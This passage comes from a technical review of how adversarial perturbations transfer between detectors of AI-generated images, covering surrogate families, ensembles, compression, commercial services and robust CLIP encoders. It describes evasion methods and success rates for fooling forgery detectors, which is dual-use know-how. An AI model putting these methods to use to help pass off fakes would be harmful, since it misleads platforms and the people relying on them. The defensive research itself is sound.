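| Surrogate | Corvi | Wang | DRCT-ConvNeXt | Ca24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi | – | 99.3% | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| Wang | 93.3% | – | 65.9% | 56.5% |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt | 7.7% | 3.6% | – | 34.5% |
| Ca24 | 7.6% | 4.2% | 5.9% | – |

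How well perturbations transfer depends heavily on the surrogate. Those made with the Corvi and Wang detectors cause an average drop of 78%, compared with 11% for those made with the other two. Knowing that the target was a CNN would have helped an attacker little if they had picked DRCT-ConvNeXt as the surrogate.

Perturbations crafted on DRCT-ConvNeXt lower its own AUROC to 0.03 but leave Corvi's at 0.89. Those crafted on Corvi lower DRCT-ConvNeXt's AUROC to 0.08. This imbalance appears at every perturbation budget. From Corvi to DRCT-ConvNeXt, the drop is 86.7% at 8/255 and 98.4% at 32/255, compared with 6.3% and 9.7% from DRCT-ConvNeXt to Corvi.

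Mavali and colleagues found the same pattern. Perturbations crafted against Corvi lowered DRCT-ConvNeXt's average AUROC from 85.6 to 0.7, while those crafted against DRCT-ConvNeXt lowered Corvi's only from 85.4 to 76.4. The imbalance had the same direction in all three image collections, unlike some of the imbalances between CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors. Both detectors were trained on the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, so the imbalance doesn't require different training data. Different data was an obvious possible explanation in Eddoubi and colleagues' grid, where Corvi had been retrained and DRCT-ConvNeXt had not.

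This result also limits what one can conclude about downsampling. A standard ConvNeXt shrinks the image in its first layer, so De Rosa and colleagues had to modify theirs. Neither of the other two teams mentions such a change to DRCT's version, so it probably still downsamples. Adversarial examples made against Corvi, which keeps the full resolution, fool it anyway. Mavali and colleagues didn't train Corvi on D³, so that dataset can't be the only reason examples made against full-resolution detectors sometimes fool downsampling ones.

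Part of the imbalance in Eddoubi and colleagues' grid may come from cropping. Their test images are 256 pixels wide. Corvi, Wang and Ca24 process the whole image, but DRCT-ConvNeXt first crops it to the central 224 by 224 pixels. A perturbation computed on DRCT-ConvNeXt alone therefore leaves the outer 23% of the image unchanged, and the ResNets still process that border. A perturbation computed on a ResNet covers the whole area that DRCT-ConvNeXt uses.

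The three CLIP-based detectors crop images in the same way. Their perturbations may therefore have a weak effect on Wang and Corvi partly because of the border that cropping removes, and partly because the families differ. The border can't be the only cause, because Ca24 also processes it, yet perturbations from the four cropping detectors lower Ca24's AUROC by 27.8 to 34.5%. Computing all perturbations on the central crop and testing every detector on that crop would show how much the border contributes.

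### The small-patch detector

A shared backbone and shared training data do not guarantee that adversarial examples transfer between detectors. Ca24 is a ResNet-50, like Wang and Corvi, and was trained on the same D³ images, but many of its filters are reduced to a single pixel. Perturbations made against Ca24 affect Wang and Corvi about as little as perturbations made against CLIP-based detectors do.

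Ca24's patches of 9 by 9 pixels may explain why its perturbations transfer poorly. A pixel can influence only the patches that contain it, and together those patches span 17 by 17 pixels, so the direction of Ca24's perturbation at one pixel depends roughly on that neighbourhood alone. Detectors that combine evidence over larger areas may barely respond to changes with no larger pattern. Perturbations from Wang and Corvi also contain local changes that Ca24 can detect, which is consistent with its much larger drops as a target.

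Ca24 is also the weakest of the four on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.84. This may reduce its value as a surrogate, but poor accuracy doesn't always prevent transfer, as Carlini and Farid's attack on the Wang detector showed.

### DRCT as a shared training scheme

DRCT-CLIP and DRCT-ConvNeXt belong to different families but share a training method. That method might have led both to rely on the same traces, which would explain why DRCT-CLIP's perturbations transfer so well to DRCT-ConvNeXt.

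UnivFD is a useful comparison because it is CLIP-based but was not trained with DRCT. In Mavali and colleagues' study, DRCT-CLIP's perturbations lower DRCT-ConvNeXt's AUROC by 49 percentage points more than UnivFD's do. In Eddoubi and colleagues' grids, DRCT-CLIP's advantage over UnivFD is 21 points at 8/255, 25 at 16/255 and 18 at 32/255.

In Mavali and colleagues' study, DRCT-CLIP is a strong surrogate for attacking DRCT-ConvNeXt, but its advantage over UnivFD is only 3 points when the target is Corvi, a CNN trained without DRCT. Its strong effect on DRCT-ConvNeXt is therefore specific to that pair and doesn't come from DRCT-CLIP being a better surrogate for CNNs in general. This is what one would expect if the training scheme mattered.

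Two other results count against the shared scheme as the main cause:

- RINE was not trained with DRCT, but its perturbations affect DRCT-ConvNeXt slightly more than DRCT-CLIP's do at 8/255 and 16/255, and slightly less at 32/255.
- In the opposite direction, the scheme brings almost no advantage in Mavali and colleagues' study. DRCT-ConvNeXt's perturbations lower DRCT-CLIP's AUROC by 29.0%, and Corvi's lower it by 27.5%.

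If shared training had aligned the two detectors' gradients, the attack should have strengthened in both directions, at least to first order. Eddoubi and colleagues' grids show an advantage in the opposite direction, but it shrinks from 17 points at 8/255 to 6 points at 32/255.

Shared DRCT training may therefore strengthen transfer between the families, but transfer can be that strong without it. To isolate the effect of DRCT, one would train the same CLIP model and the same ConvNeXt with and without it, then compare transfer across all four combinations.

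### Augmentation

Augmentation is the most cleanly tested training choice. De Rosa and colleagues' lightly augmented detectors were trained on compressed and blurred images. Their heavily augmented detectors were also trained on images with changes of scale, missing patches, added noise and altered colours. The two full-resolution ResNet-50s differ only in augmentation, and attacks transfer very well between them.

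Adversarial examples also transfer very well between the lightly augmented ResNet-50 and the heavily augmented ConvNeXt. So a difference in augmentation doesn't seriously hinder transfer, at least among full-resolution CNNs trained on the same images.

In both architectures, perturbations made against the heavily augmented detector cover a wider range of frequencies. Heavily augmented detectors might therefore be better surrogates, because their perturbations could affect targets sensitive to different frequencies. De Rosa and colleagues don't report a separate test of this.

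### Training data

Attacks transfer poorly between CLIP-based and CNN-based detectors even when the detectors share a training set. Eddoubi and colleagues trained the CLIP-based UnivFD and two ResNet detectors, Wang and Corvi, on the same D³ images. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the four attacks between UnivFD and the ResNets lower AUROC by an average of only 6.7%. Attacks can transfer far better between CLIP-based detectors, even when their training data differs. Perturbations from UnivFD lower the AUROC of RINE and DRCT-CLIP, which kept their published weights, by 92.4% and 95.3%.

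These comparisons show that training data can't account for the broad difference between the families in that grid, though it may still have an effect. In a larger experiment on manipulated faces, Mamede and colleagues found that training data had a significant effect when other properties matched. No comparable experiment exists for CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors of fully generated images.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, used a design that could fill this gap, although they applied it to other detectors. They studied three methods that pass an image through part or all of a generative model and measure how much the result differs from the original:

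- DIRE reconstructs the whole image with a diffusion model and trains a classifier on the differences between pixels.
- LaRE² adds noise to a compressed version of the image and measures how well a diffusion model predicts that noise.
- AEROBLADE sends the image through an autoencoder, with no diffusion step, and compares the output with the original. It needs only a decision threshold and no trained classifier.

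The team trained one detector for each pairing of method and source of generated images, 12 in total. The four sources were the diffusion models ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and VQDM, and the newer FLUX. The team could then vary the training source alone, the method alone, or both. All attacks limited the perturbation to 8/255 in the ∞-norm.

White-box attacks reduced accuracy to nearly 0%. The attacks still fooled the target in almost every combination when it used the same method but a different training source. They also transferred between methods when the training source was the same. Across methods, accuracy averaged over all combinations of training sources fell to between 49.3% and 52.0%.

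Using a different training set or method did not block these attacks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on different generators have similar decision boundaries, since each detector also recognises images from the generators the others were trained on. This explanation fits LaRE² better than DIRE, whose accuracy on unattacked images falls considerably for some unfamiliar generators.

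Jiang and colleagues found that the targets assign almost every attacked image to the same class, so an accuracy of 50% here does not mean that the perturbation reverses half of the labels. They saw similar behaviour on images of pure random noise. AEROBLADE labelled all of these as real, while an ADM-trained DIRE labelled them all as generated. The transferred perturbations seem to destroy the evidence that the detector uses, whereas the white-box ones reverse it.

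Random corruption can't explain every collapse in accuracy. On FLUX images, Gaussian noise with the same maximum perturbation budget left DIRE and LaRE² with about 85% and 75% accuracy, respectively. However, accuracy alone doesn't show whether a new threshold could recover some of the lost performance.

All three methods rely on reconstruction errors, though they compute them differently. Their strong transfer therefore doesn't contradict the weak transfer between CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors, which may use separate traces. A matching experiment for those two families would train several designs from each on each of several datasets, so that the effects of design and data could be separated. Eddoubi and colleagues' retrained and original weights cover only a few of these combinations so far.

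### Frozen and fine-tuned CLIP

No experiment isolates the effect of fine-tuning CLIP. De Rosa and colleagues' frozen and fine-tuned detectors also differ in encoder size and added layers. The two frozen encoders come from different pre-trained models, CLIP and EVA-CLIP. Any of these differences could affect how well adversarial examples transfer.

Average transfer among the four is still fairly good, and the team describes the properties of their perturbations as rather stable. Adversarial examples can evidently transfer between CLIP-based detectors whose weights don't match exactly, but this result gives little indication of how much matching weights help.

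Results for DRCT-CLIP can't settle the matter because neither Eddoubi and colleagues nor Mavali and colleagues specify whether its encoder was frozen or fine-tuned. A direct test would be to train two detectors with the same CLIP encoder, added layers and training images, freezing the encoder in only one. The result matters for defence because fine-tuned weights, unlike those of a public encoder, can be kept secret.

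### Shared frozen weights

For two detectors on the same frozen encoder, there is a mathematical reason to expect strong transfer. Let $F(x)$ be the encoder's features for an image $x$, and let the matrix $J$ contain the derivatives of those features with respect to the pixels. A linear layer with weights $w$ produces the raw score $w^\top F(x)$ plus a constant, and the gradient of that score is $J^\top w$. The cosine between the gradients of two such detectors is

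$$\cos\theta=\frac{w_1^\top JJ^\top w_2}{\|J^\top w_1\|_2\,\|J^\top w_2\|_2}.$$

Both detectors have the same $J$, so their gradients can be similar even when their linear layers differ. For example, an encoder might have only two features that respond to unrelated pixel patterns, the first ten times as strongly as the second. Then $JJ^\top$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, but the cosine between the detectors' gradients is $(100-1)/101$, or about 0.98, because both gradients depend mainly on the first feature.

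Real encoders have hundreds of features, and their sensitivity may be less concentrated. *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an attacker gains from knowing only the frozen encoder. The attacks targeted detectors built on three vision transformers: CLIP, Swin and DINOv2. Swin, which processes an image in local windows and gradually merges them, was trained on labelled images, and DINOv2 was trained on images alone. Each detector had two trained layers on top of its encoder, and the attacker didn't know the weights of those layers.

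Pushing an image's features away from their original values was not very effective. A large push can go in the wrong direction and make a generated image look more generated. The team's attack first learns the right direction by training a small layer to place real and generated images near the matching encoded phrase, "the image is real" or "the image is fake". PGD then moves each image's features away from the correct phrase and towards the wrong one, without using the target's output.

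The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused the target detector to misclassify at 8/255. In these tests, the attacker's model was trained on the same images, with the same augmentation, as the target detector.

| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with full access | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Pushing the features away | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| The same, after a trained linear layer | 83% | 84% | 49% |
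| Musso and colleagues' attack | 100% | 99% | 56% |

Attackers who knew only the encoder did almost as well as those who knew the whole detector. The test collection contains nine generated images for every real one, so these rates mostly reflect missed fakes. For CLIP and Swin, the AUROC also fell to 0.00, which means the attacks affected real images too.

Musso and colleagues then took away parts of the attacker's remaining knowledge, using the CLIP-based detector as the target.

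| What the attacker got wrong or lacked | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Number of added layers (one or three) | 98.1 to 99.0% |
| All but 100 real and 100 generated training images | 98.5% |
| Augmentation | 98.5% |
| Augmentation and all but 200 training images | 96.0% |
| Training dataset | 85.0% |
| Training dataset and augmentation | 70.0% |

The closest thing to a ranking of training details covers only one encoder and one attack. In that test, the training dataset matters more than the number of added layers, the amount of data or the augmentation. The factors also interact. Not knowing the augmentation lowers the attack's success rate by only 1.5 percentage points when the attacker has the right dataset, but by 15 when the attacker has the wrong one. Even with the wrong dataset and unknown augmentation, the attack fools the detector on most of the images that it had classified correctly.

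UnivFD and RINE share an encoder, so the strong transfer between them is closer to a gray-box result than to a black-box one. Musso and colleagues leave fine-tuned encoders to future work, so their figures can't be extended to detectors whose encoder weights are secret.

### CLIP, Swin and DINOv2

Musso and colleagues also tested their perturbations on detectors with a different encoder. Perturbations transferred between the CLIP and Swin detectors with a success rate of about 56%, and the AUROC fell to about 0.35. Perturbations from CLIP and Swin fooled the DINOv2 detector on only 8 to 10% of images, while those from DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector on 31% and the Swin detector on 28%.

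Transfer from the three transformers ranges from fairly strong to very weak, much as it does from the four CNNs. Being a transformer is therefore not enough to make a model a good surrogate for a CLIP-based detector. The encoder's weights and pre-training matter too, but this experiment can't separate their effects from those of architecture because all three change together.

Musso and colleagues suggest that CLIP and Swin transfer well because their pre-training objectives are similar. That is hard to accept, since CLIP learned to match images with text and Swin learned from labels. The team draws this same contrast when explaining DINOv2's robustness. Shared architectural features or similar frequencies are just as plausible as explanations.

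DINOv2's resistance has been attributed partly to its training and partly to *register tokens*, extra tokens that absorb unusually large values inside the transformer. Eddoubi and colleagues' benchmark includes DINOv2-based detectors with and without registers. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, perturbations computed jointly on their seven detectors lowered AUROC by 12.6% with registers and 14.7% without them. A detector based on a very small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, lost 14.2%. Registers therefore seem to make little difference to transferred attacks, and the resistance is not unique to DINOv2.

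The attack may also have been too weak. Even with full access, PGD fooled Musso and colleagues' DINOv2-based detector on only 62% of images, whereas De Rosa and colleagues reached 100% on all eight of their detectors. Without results from a stronger white-box attack, it is unclear how much of DINOv2's apparent resistance comes from the encoder and how much from the weakness of the attack.

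## Does weak transfer between families protect detectors in use?

Weak transfer protects a detector mainly against an attacker who computes a perturbation on a single surrogate from a different family. In Eddoubi and colleagues' grid at 16/255, such attacks lowered AUROC by only 16.5% on average, little more than random noise did. The attacker also can't tell from the surrogate whether the perturbation will transfer, because it fools the surrogate either way.

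AUROC overstates this protection in practice, though, because a platform has to choose a threshold that rarely flags real photographs. Mavali and colleagues also report the share of generated images that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of real images. This share falls from 59.7% to 22.6% on average across their eight cross-family attacks. For example, Corvi's perturbations lower UnivFD's AUROC from 91.4 to 77.5, but they cut the share of generated images it catches from 65.9% to 36.1%.

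These figures are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary forgery. The team perturbed real images as well as generated ones, which made some photographs look generated and raised the threshold needed to keep false alarms at 5%. A forger who alters only generated images faces the lower threshold that a platform sets on ordinary photographs.

### Fooling two detectors at once

If a perturbation rarely fools both families, a platform could run one detector from each family. How much this helps depends on how the platform combines the two scores. The table assumes that each detector wrongly flags 5% of real photographs and that the two make these errors independently.

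| Rule | To pass off a generated image | To get a photograph flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either detector does | Fool both | Fool one | 9.75% |
| Flag only if both do | Fool one | Fool both | 0.25% |
| Flag if the average score is high | Fool one badly or both slightly | Fool one badly or both slightly | Depends on the threshold |

Averaging the two detectors' scores can fail even when an attack fools only one of them. Suppose a perturbation computed on a CNN lowers the CNN-based detector's score for a generated image to 0.02, while the CLIP-based detector still gives it 0.90. The average is 0.46, so the image passes as real at a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 would catch it, but would also flag any real photograph that one detector scores at 0.8 and the other at 0.

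Averaging the raw scores can be worse. They have no lower limit, so a very low score from one fooled detector can outweigh even a high score from the other.

The either-detector rule avoids this problem but produces more false alarms. If the two detectors make independent mistakes, together they would flag 9,750 of 100,000 real photographs, instead of the 5,000 that each would flag alone. The total would be closer to 5,000 if they often flagged the same photographs, but under the complementarity conjecture they rely on different evidence and so may make different mistakes. To bring the combined rate back to 5%, the platform would have to limit each detector's false alarm rate to about 2.5%, and each would then catch fewer generated images.

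In Mavali and colleagues' tests, with each detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate, UnivFD catches 65.9% of unattacked generated images and Corvi catches 60.1%. If their misses were independent, the pair would catch about 86%. Perturbations made with DRCT-CLIP reduce UnivFD's share to 0.1% and Corvi's to 27.2%, so the pair would catch about 27%. That is far more than UnivFD would catch alone, but an attacker with one surrogate would still get almost three quarters of the images through.

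The either-detector rule also makes it easier to discredit a real photograph, since an attacker needs to fool only one detector. Transferred attacks are less worrying here, because De Rosa and colleagues found that perturbations crafted against CNN-based detectors make CLIP-based detectors flag real images only when they are strong enough to visibly distort the image.

The harder case for the defender is an attacker who expects both families. Suppose a perturbation of length $r$ in the 2-norm is just enough to fool each detector separately, and the two gradients are perpendicular. To first order, neither perturbation affects the other detector, so their sum fools both. By Pythagoras, its length is

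$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=\sqrt{2}\,r\approx 1.41\,r .$$

This attacker therefore needs 41% more perturbation to fool two detectors instead of one, which lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio by about 3 decibels. The attacker may not need access to either detector. Eddoubi and colleagues computed perturbations jointly on surrogates from both families, and at 8/255 these lowered AUROC to 0.26 for Corvi and 0.22 for UnivFD. However, each surrogate pool included a detector closely related to the target. They also computed a separate perturbation for each target, so their result doesn't show how often a single image would fool both.

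### Tests of combined detectors

None of the transfer studies tests an attack on a system that combines a CNN-based detector with a CLIP-based one, and Awad and colleagues explicitly exclude ensembles and adaptive defences. The closest test is in *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022), which divided an image's frequencies among several models without overlap.

This works because traces of a generator occur throughout the frequency spectrum. A simple CNN could detect generated images well from a random selection of about 6% of the frequencies. Hooda and colleagues ranked the frequencies by how strongly an attack exploits them, then assigned them to the models in turn. They did this to make the models about equally robust, since an attacker would otherwise concentrate on the weakest. They also trained each model on adversarial examples. The complete system reached an average precision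 of up to 93% on unattacked images.

They consider two voting rules: *at-least-one* voting, which flags an image if any model does, and *majority* voting, which flags it if at least half of the models do. With two detectors, the rules are the same, because one model is half of them.

Their mathematical argument counts the directions in which an attack can succeed. Let $g$ be the gradient of a model's loss, $\epsilon$ the largest allowed length of a perturbation and $\gamma$ the increase in loss that causes an error. A perturbation can succeed only if $g$ has a component of at least $\gamma/\epsilon$ along its direction. The squares of the components along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than $\|g\|_2^2$, so the number $k$ of perpendicular directions that work is at most

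$$k=\frac{\epsilon^2\|g\|_2^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

If $n$ equally sensitive models share no frequencies, their gradients are perpendicular, and at-least-one voting divides the number of adversarial directions by $n$. For example, if one model has 100 such directions, a pair has 50. An attacker searching blindly is less likely to find one, but the reduction matters much less against an attacker who can compute the gradients, because one direction is enough. The argument would also apply to a CNN-based and a CLIP-based detector with perpendicular gradients, but these two use overlapping frequencies and may differ greatly in robustness.

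In one comparison, attacks succeeded 28% of the time against D4 and more than 90% of the time against other defences, including EnsembleDet. EnsembleDet combines different network architectures in the hope that they will learn different features. Pairing a CNN with CLIP relies on the same hope, although EnsembleDet was not designed around that split. Hooda and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that an arbitrary ensemble is not necessarily more robust.

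Hooda and colleagues tested attackers who could adapt to some extent. They used query attacks, which respond to the output of the whole system, and added attacks adapted to its use of frequencies and to post-processing. They left attacks that use the models' weights and gradients to future work. Their results therefore support separating the models' inputs as a defence against query attacks, but provide little evidence about transfer from a well-chosen set of surrogates.

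### Resizing and compression

Social media platforms usually shrink and compress images, which might remove a faint perturbation before the image reaches the detector. Mavali and colleagues simulated this at two levels. At the medium level, which they consider closest to ordinary sharing, they shrank images to 75% of their size and saved them as JPEGs at quality 50. At the high level, they blurred the images, shrank them to 50%, used JPEG quality 20 and added strong random noise. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over detector pairs for the two kinds of attack.

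| PGD attack | No degradation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 80.1 | 66.6 |
| From the other family | 60.4 | 64.7 | 57.3 |
| From the same family | 25.7 | 43.3 | 54.9 |

Medium degradation weakens same-family attacks considerably but leaves them stronger than cross-family ones. After high degradation, the choice of family hardly matters, because all the averages are fairly close to chance.

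Recovery varies widely between pairs of detectors. DRCT-CLIP's perturbations reduce UnivFD's AUROC to 18.0, but medium degradation raises it to 61.5. Corvi's perturbations reduce DRCT-ConvNeXt's AUROC to 0.7, and the same degradation raises it only to 5.5. Shrinking and compression mostly remove fine detail, and CNN-based perturbations contain more of it, so degradation should have weakened Corvi's attack more. Perhaps Corvi's perturbations push DRCT-ConvNeXt so far past its threshold that they still fool it when weakened, but an AUROC near zero can't show how far past the threshold they push it.

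When the surrogate and target come from different families, medium degradation helps CLIP-based targets more than CNN-based ones. Under attack from CNN-based surrogates, the average AUROC of CLIP-based targets rises from 71.0 to 76.8, close to the 81.4 they reach on degraded images without an attack. Under attack from CLIP-based surrogates, the average for CNN-based targets rises only from 49.8 to 52.7, compared with 78.9 on degraded images without an attack. In three of the four pairs with a CLIP-based surrogate and a CNN-based target, degradation lowers the target's AUROC further.

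Eddoubi and colleagues found a similar difference with milder compression. They computed perturbations jointly on all detectors except the target, then saved the images as JPEGs at quality 75. At 8/255, compression reduced UnivFD's relative AUROC drop from 75.3% to 21.4%, but Corvi's only from 73.4% to 55.2%. They measured each drop from the AUROC on uncompressed images, so part of the remaining drop may come from compression itself.

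Awad and colleagues did include that control, and their results show that perturbations from a poor surrogate can make compressed images easier to detect. JPEG compression at quality 75 alone lowers RINE's recall from 96.0 to 72.9%. When the compressed images also carry perturbations computed on GramNet, RINE catches 84.8% of them with MIG and 86.0% with MuMoDIG. Perturbations transferred between the two CLIP-based detectors still work after compression. D³ catches 63.2% of compressed images without an attack, but only 10.9% with MIG perturbations computed on RINE and 6.2% with MuMoDIG.

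The type of processing matters as much as its strength. Perturbations computed on RINE reduce GramNet's recall to almost zero. Shrinking the images to half their size leaves it at 1.1 to 3.4%, but blurring them restores it to at least 98.5%, about the same as for blurred images without an attack. A platform can't simply blur every image, because blurring lowers RINE's recall on unattacked images to 78.9%.

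Degradation also weakens detection when there is no attack, and it affects the CNN-based detectors more. In Mavali and colleagues' test, high degradation alone leaves UnivFD's AUROC at 89.7 but reduces Corvi's to 55.9 and DRCT-ConvNeXt's to 46.8. DRCT-CLIP falls to 73.8 but remains useful. On such images, the CNN-based half of a combined detector would add false alarms and hardly any detection. A forger could therefore degrade an image deliberately and concentrate on fooling the CLIP-based half.

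The results for attacked images at the high degradation level are hard to interpret. UnivFD's AUROC is between 63.7 and 70.3 under the query attack and every transferred attack except the diverse-input one. The query attack's perturbations have an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 49.5 decibels, so they are typically much fainter than the noise added by the degradation. It seems unlikely that such faint perturbations would survive the degradation and lower AUROC as much as the other attacks do. A difference in how the team prepared attacked and unattacked images, such as their size before degradation, would better explain the similar values.

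Attackers can also prepare for processing by using the diverse-input attack, which resizes the image while computing the perturbation. After medium degradation, UnivFD has an AUROC of 51.5 under the ordinary joint attack but 6.0 under the diverse-input version. These figures come from Mavali and colleagues, whose tables give inconsistent results for the joint attacks on some other detectors but consistent results for UnivFD.

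Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, optimised perturbations through simulated resizing, compression and screenshots. They changed only a strip covering 22% of the image's height, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. In their main results, the AUROC of a frozen CLIP detector fell from 0.996 to 0.705, and it missed 78% of generated images. In a second analysis of what they describe as the same test, AUROC fell only to 0.938 and the detector missed 35.6%.

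The smaller effect is more credible. Budhkar and colleagues report both the larger effect and an accuracy of 88.5%, but a detector that misses 78% of generated images can't exceed 61% accuracy on a balanced test set. They also computed the perturbations on the detector they tested, so their experiment shows that an attack can survive processing, but not that it transfers between families.

### Commercial detectors

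Commercial services are the most realistic targets, since attackers don't know their architecture. Mavali and colleagues used the diverse-input method for their joint attack on HIVE. They tested 200 images, half from Synthbuster and half from Chameleon, through HIVE's free web interface, which limited how many they could submit.

At 8/255, HIVE's average AUROC fell from 98.9 to 76.6, and the share of generated images it caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 99% to 30%. At 4/255, that share fell to 62%. HIVE's developers confirmed that the results were valid.

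How much the attack helped a forger depended on the images. On Synthbuster, accuracy at HIVE's suggested threshold fell from 100 to 65%. On Chameleon, much of the loss in accuracy came from real photographs that HIVE flagged as generated. Mavali and colleagues suggest that strong noise on these high-resolution images resembles the traces a generator leaves. If so, the errors would reflect a general weakness to added noise rather than a flaw that HIVE shares with the surrogates. The test did not include random noise for comparison, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

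Eddoubi and colleagues computed perturbations jointly on their seven detectors, then tested HIVE and another service, Sightengine, on 50 real and 50 generated images with and without the perturbations. The table shows the share of generated images that each service detected at a threshold of 0.5.

| Service | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 66% | 0% |
| HIVE | 60% | 44% |

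Both services labelled every real image correctly, but the test included no attacked photographs, so it didn't measure whether attacks cause more false alarms. Sightengine's failure is too large to be due to chance. HIVE's drop was a net loss of eight images out of 50. HIVE also missed 40% of the generated images before any attack, though it was nearly perfect in the other study. The two studies used different images, and Eddoubi and colleagues' images are compressed to match real photographs, which makes them harder to detect.

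These tests show that an attacker doesn't need to know a service's architecture. They don't show whether weak transfer between the families would have stopped an attack that used surrogates from only one family, because both teams used surrogates from both. The only hint is a single example, in which noise that Eddoubi and colleagues computed on Corvi alone changed Sightengine's classification of a generated image from fake with 70% confidence to real with 91% confidence. Sightengine may use a CNN, or its classification of that image may have been easy to change.

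### An adversarially trained CLIP encoder

Another approach is to make the CLIP-based detector itself harder to fool. Mavali and colleagues replaced UnivFD's encoder with RobustCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to keep its features stable under adversarial perturbations. As in the original detector, they trained only the linear layer. They tested two versions, R2 and R4, with encoders fine-tuned against perturbations of 2/255 and 4/255. The table gives AUROCs on undegraded images, with attacks at 8/255.

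| Attack | UnivFD | R2 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 72.3 | 76.5 |
| Joint attack | 0.0 | 75.8 | 78.1 |
| Diverse-input | 0.1 | 60.5 | 72.2 |
| Universal | 28.6 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Query | 66.2 | 76.5 | 78.2 |

The improvement is large under every attack except the query attack, which was already weak. The paper's text gives 68.9 and 75.7 for the diverse-input attack, while its table gives 60.5 and 72.2. R4 resists this attack better than R2 by either set of figures, but it is less accurate on ordinary images.

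Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. At a 5% false-alarm rate, R4 catches 54.4% of unattacked generated images, 11.5 percentage points fewer than UnivFD. Under the diverse-input attack, it catches 29.7% while UnivFD catches none. At these rates, R4 would catch more images overall only if attackers had perturbed at least 28% of the generated images a platform receives. R2 loses less on unattacked images but catches only 16.9% of attacked ones, and its break-even point is about 17%. A platform that mostly receives casual uploads might do better with the ordinary encoder, although a few deliberate forgeries may matter more to it than their share of uploads suggests.

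These calculations assume that attackers don't adapt to the new encoder. Mavali and colleagues write only that they used the same attacks as before, and don't say whether they recomputed the perturbations. For the joint, diverse-input and universal attacks, UnivFD's figures match those for perturbations computed on the other three detectors. None of those three has a robust encoder, and the researchers could have tested all three versions of UnivFD on the same perturbed images.

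PGD lowered UnivFD's AUROC to 0.1, far lower than it did with perturbations computed on any other detector, so the team probably computed these perturbations on UnivFD itself. If they had also recomputed them on R2 and R4, PGD should have done more damage than attacks transferred from other detectors. But the transferred diverse-input attack did more damage to both, so the team most likely tested R2 and R4 on perturbations made for the ordinary UnivFD.

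If so, the results show that perturbations made for ordinary detectors transfer poorly to a robust encoder, even within the CLIP family. They don't show how the defence performs against an attacker who knows about it. RobustCLIP is a published model, and Musso and colleagues fooled a detector on ordinary CLIP almost every time when they knew its encoder but not its added layers. Testing the defence against such an attacker would require running their attack and PGD on RobustCLIP itself and measuring how many of the resulting images R2 and R4 still catch.
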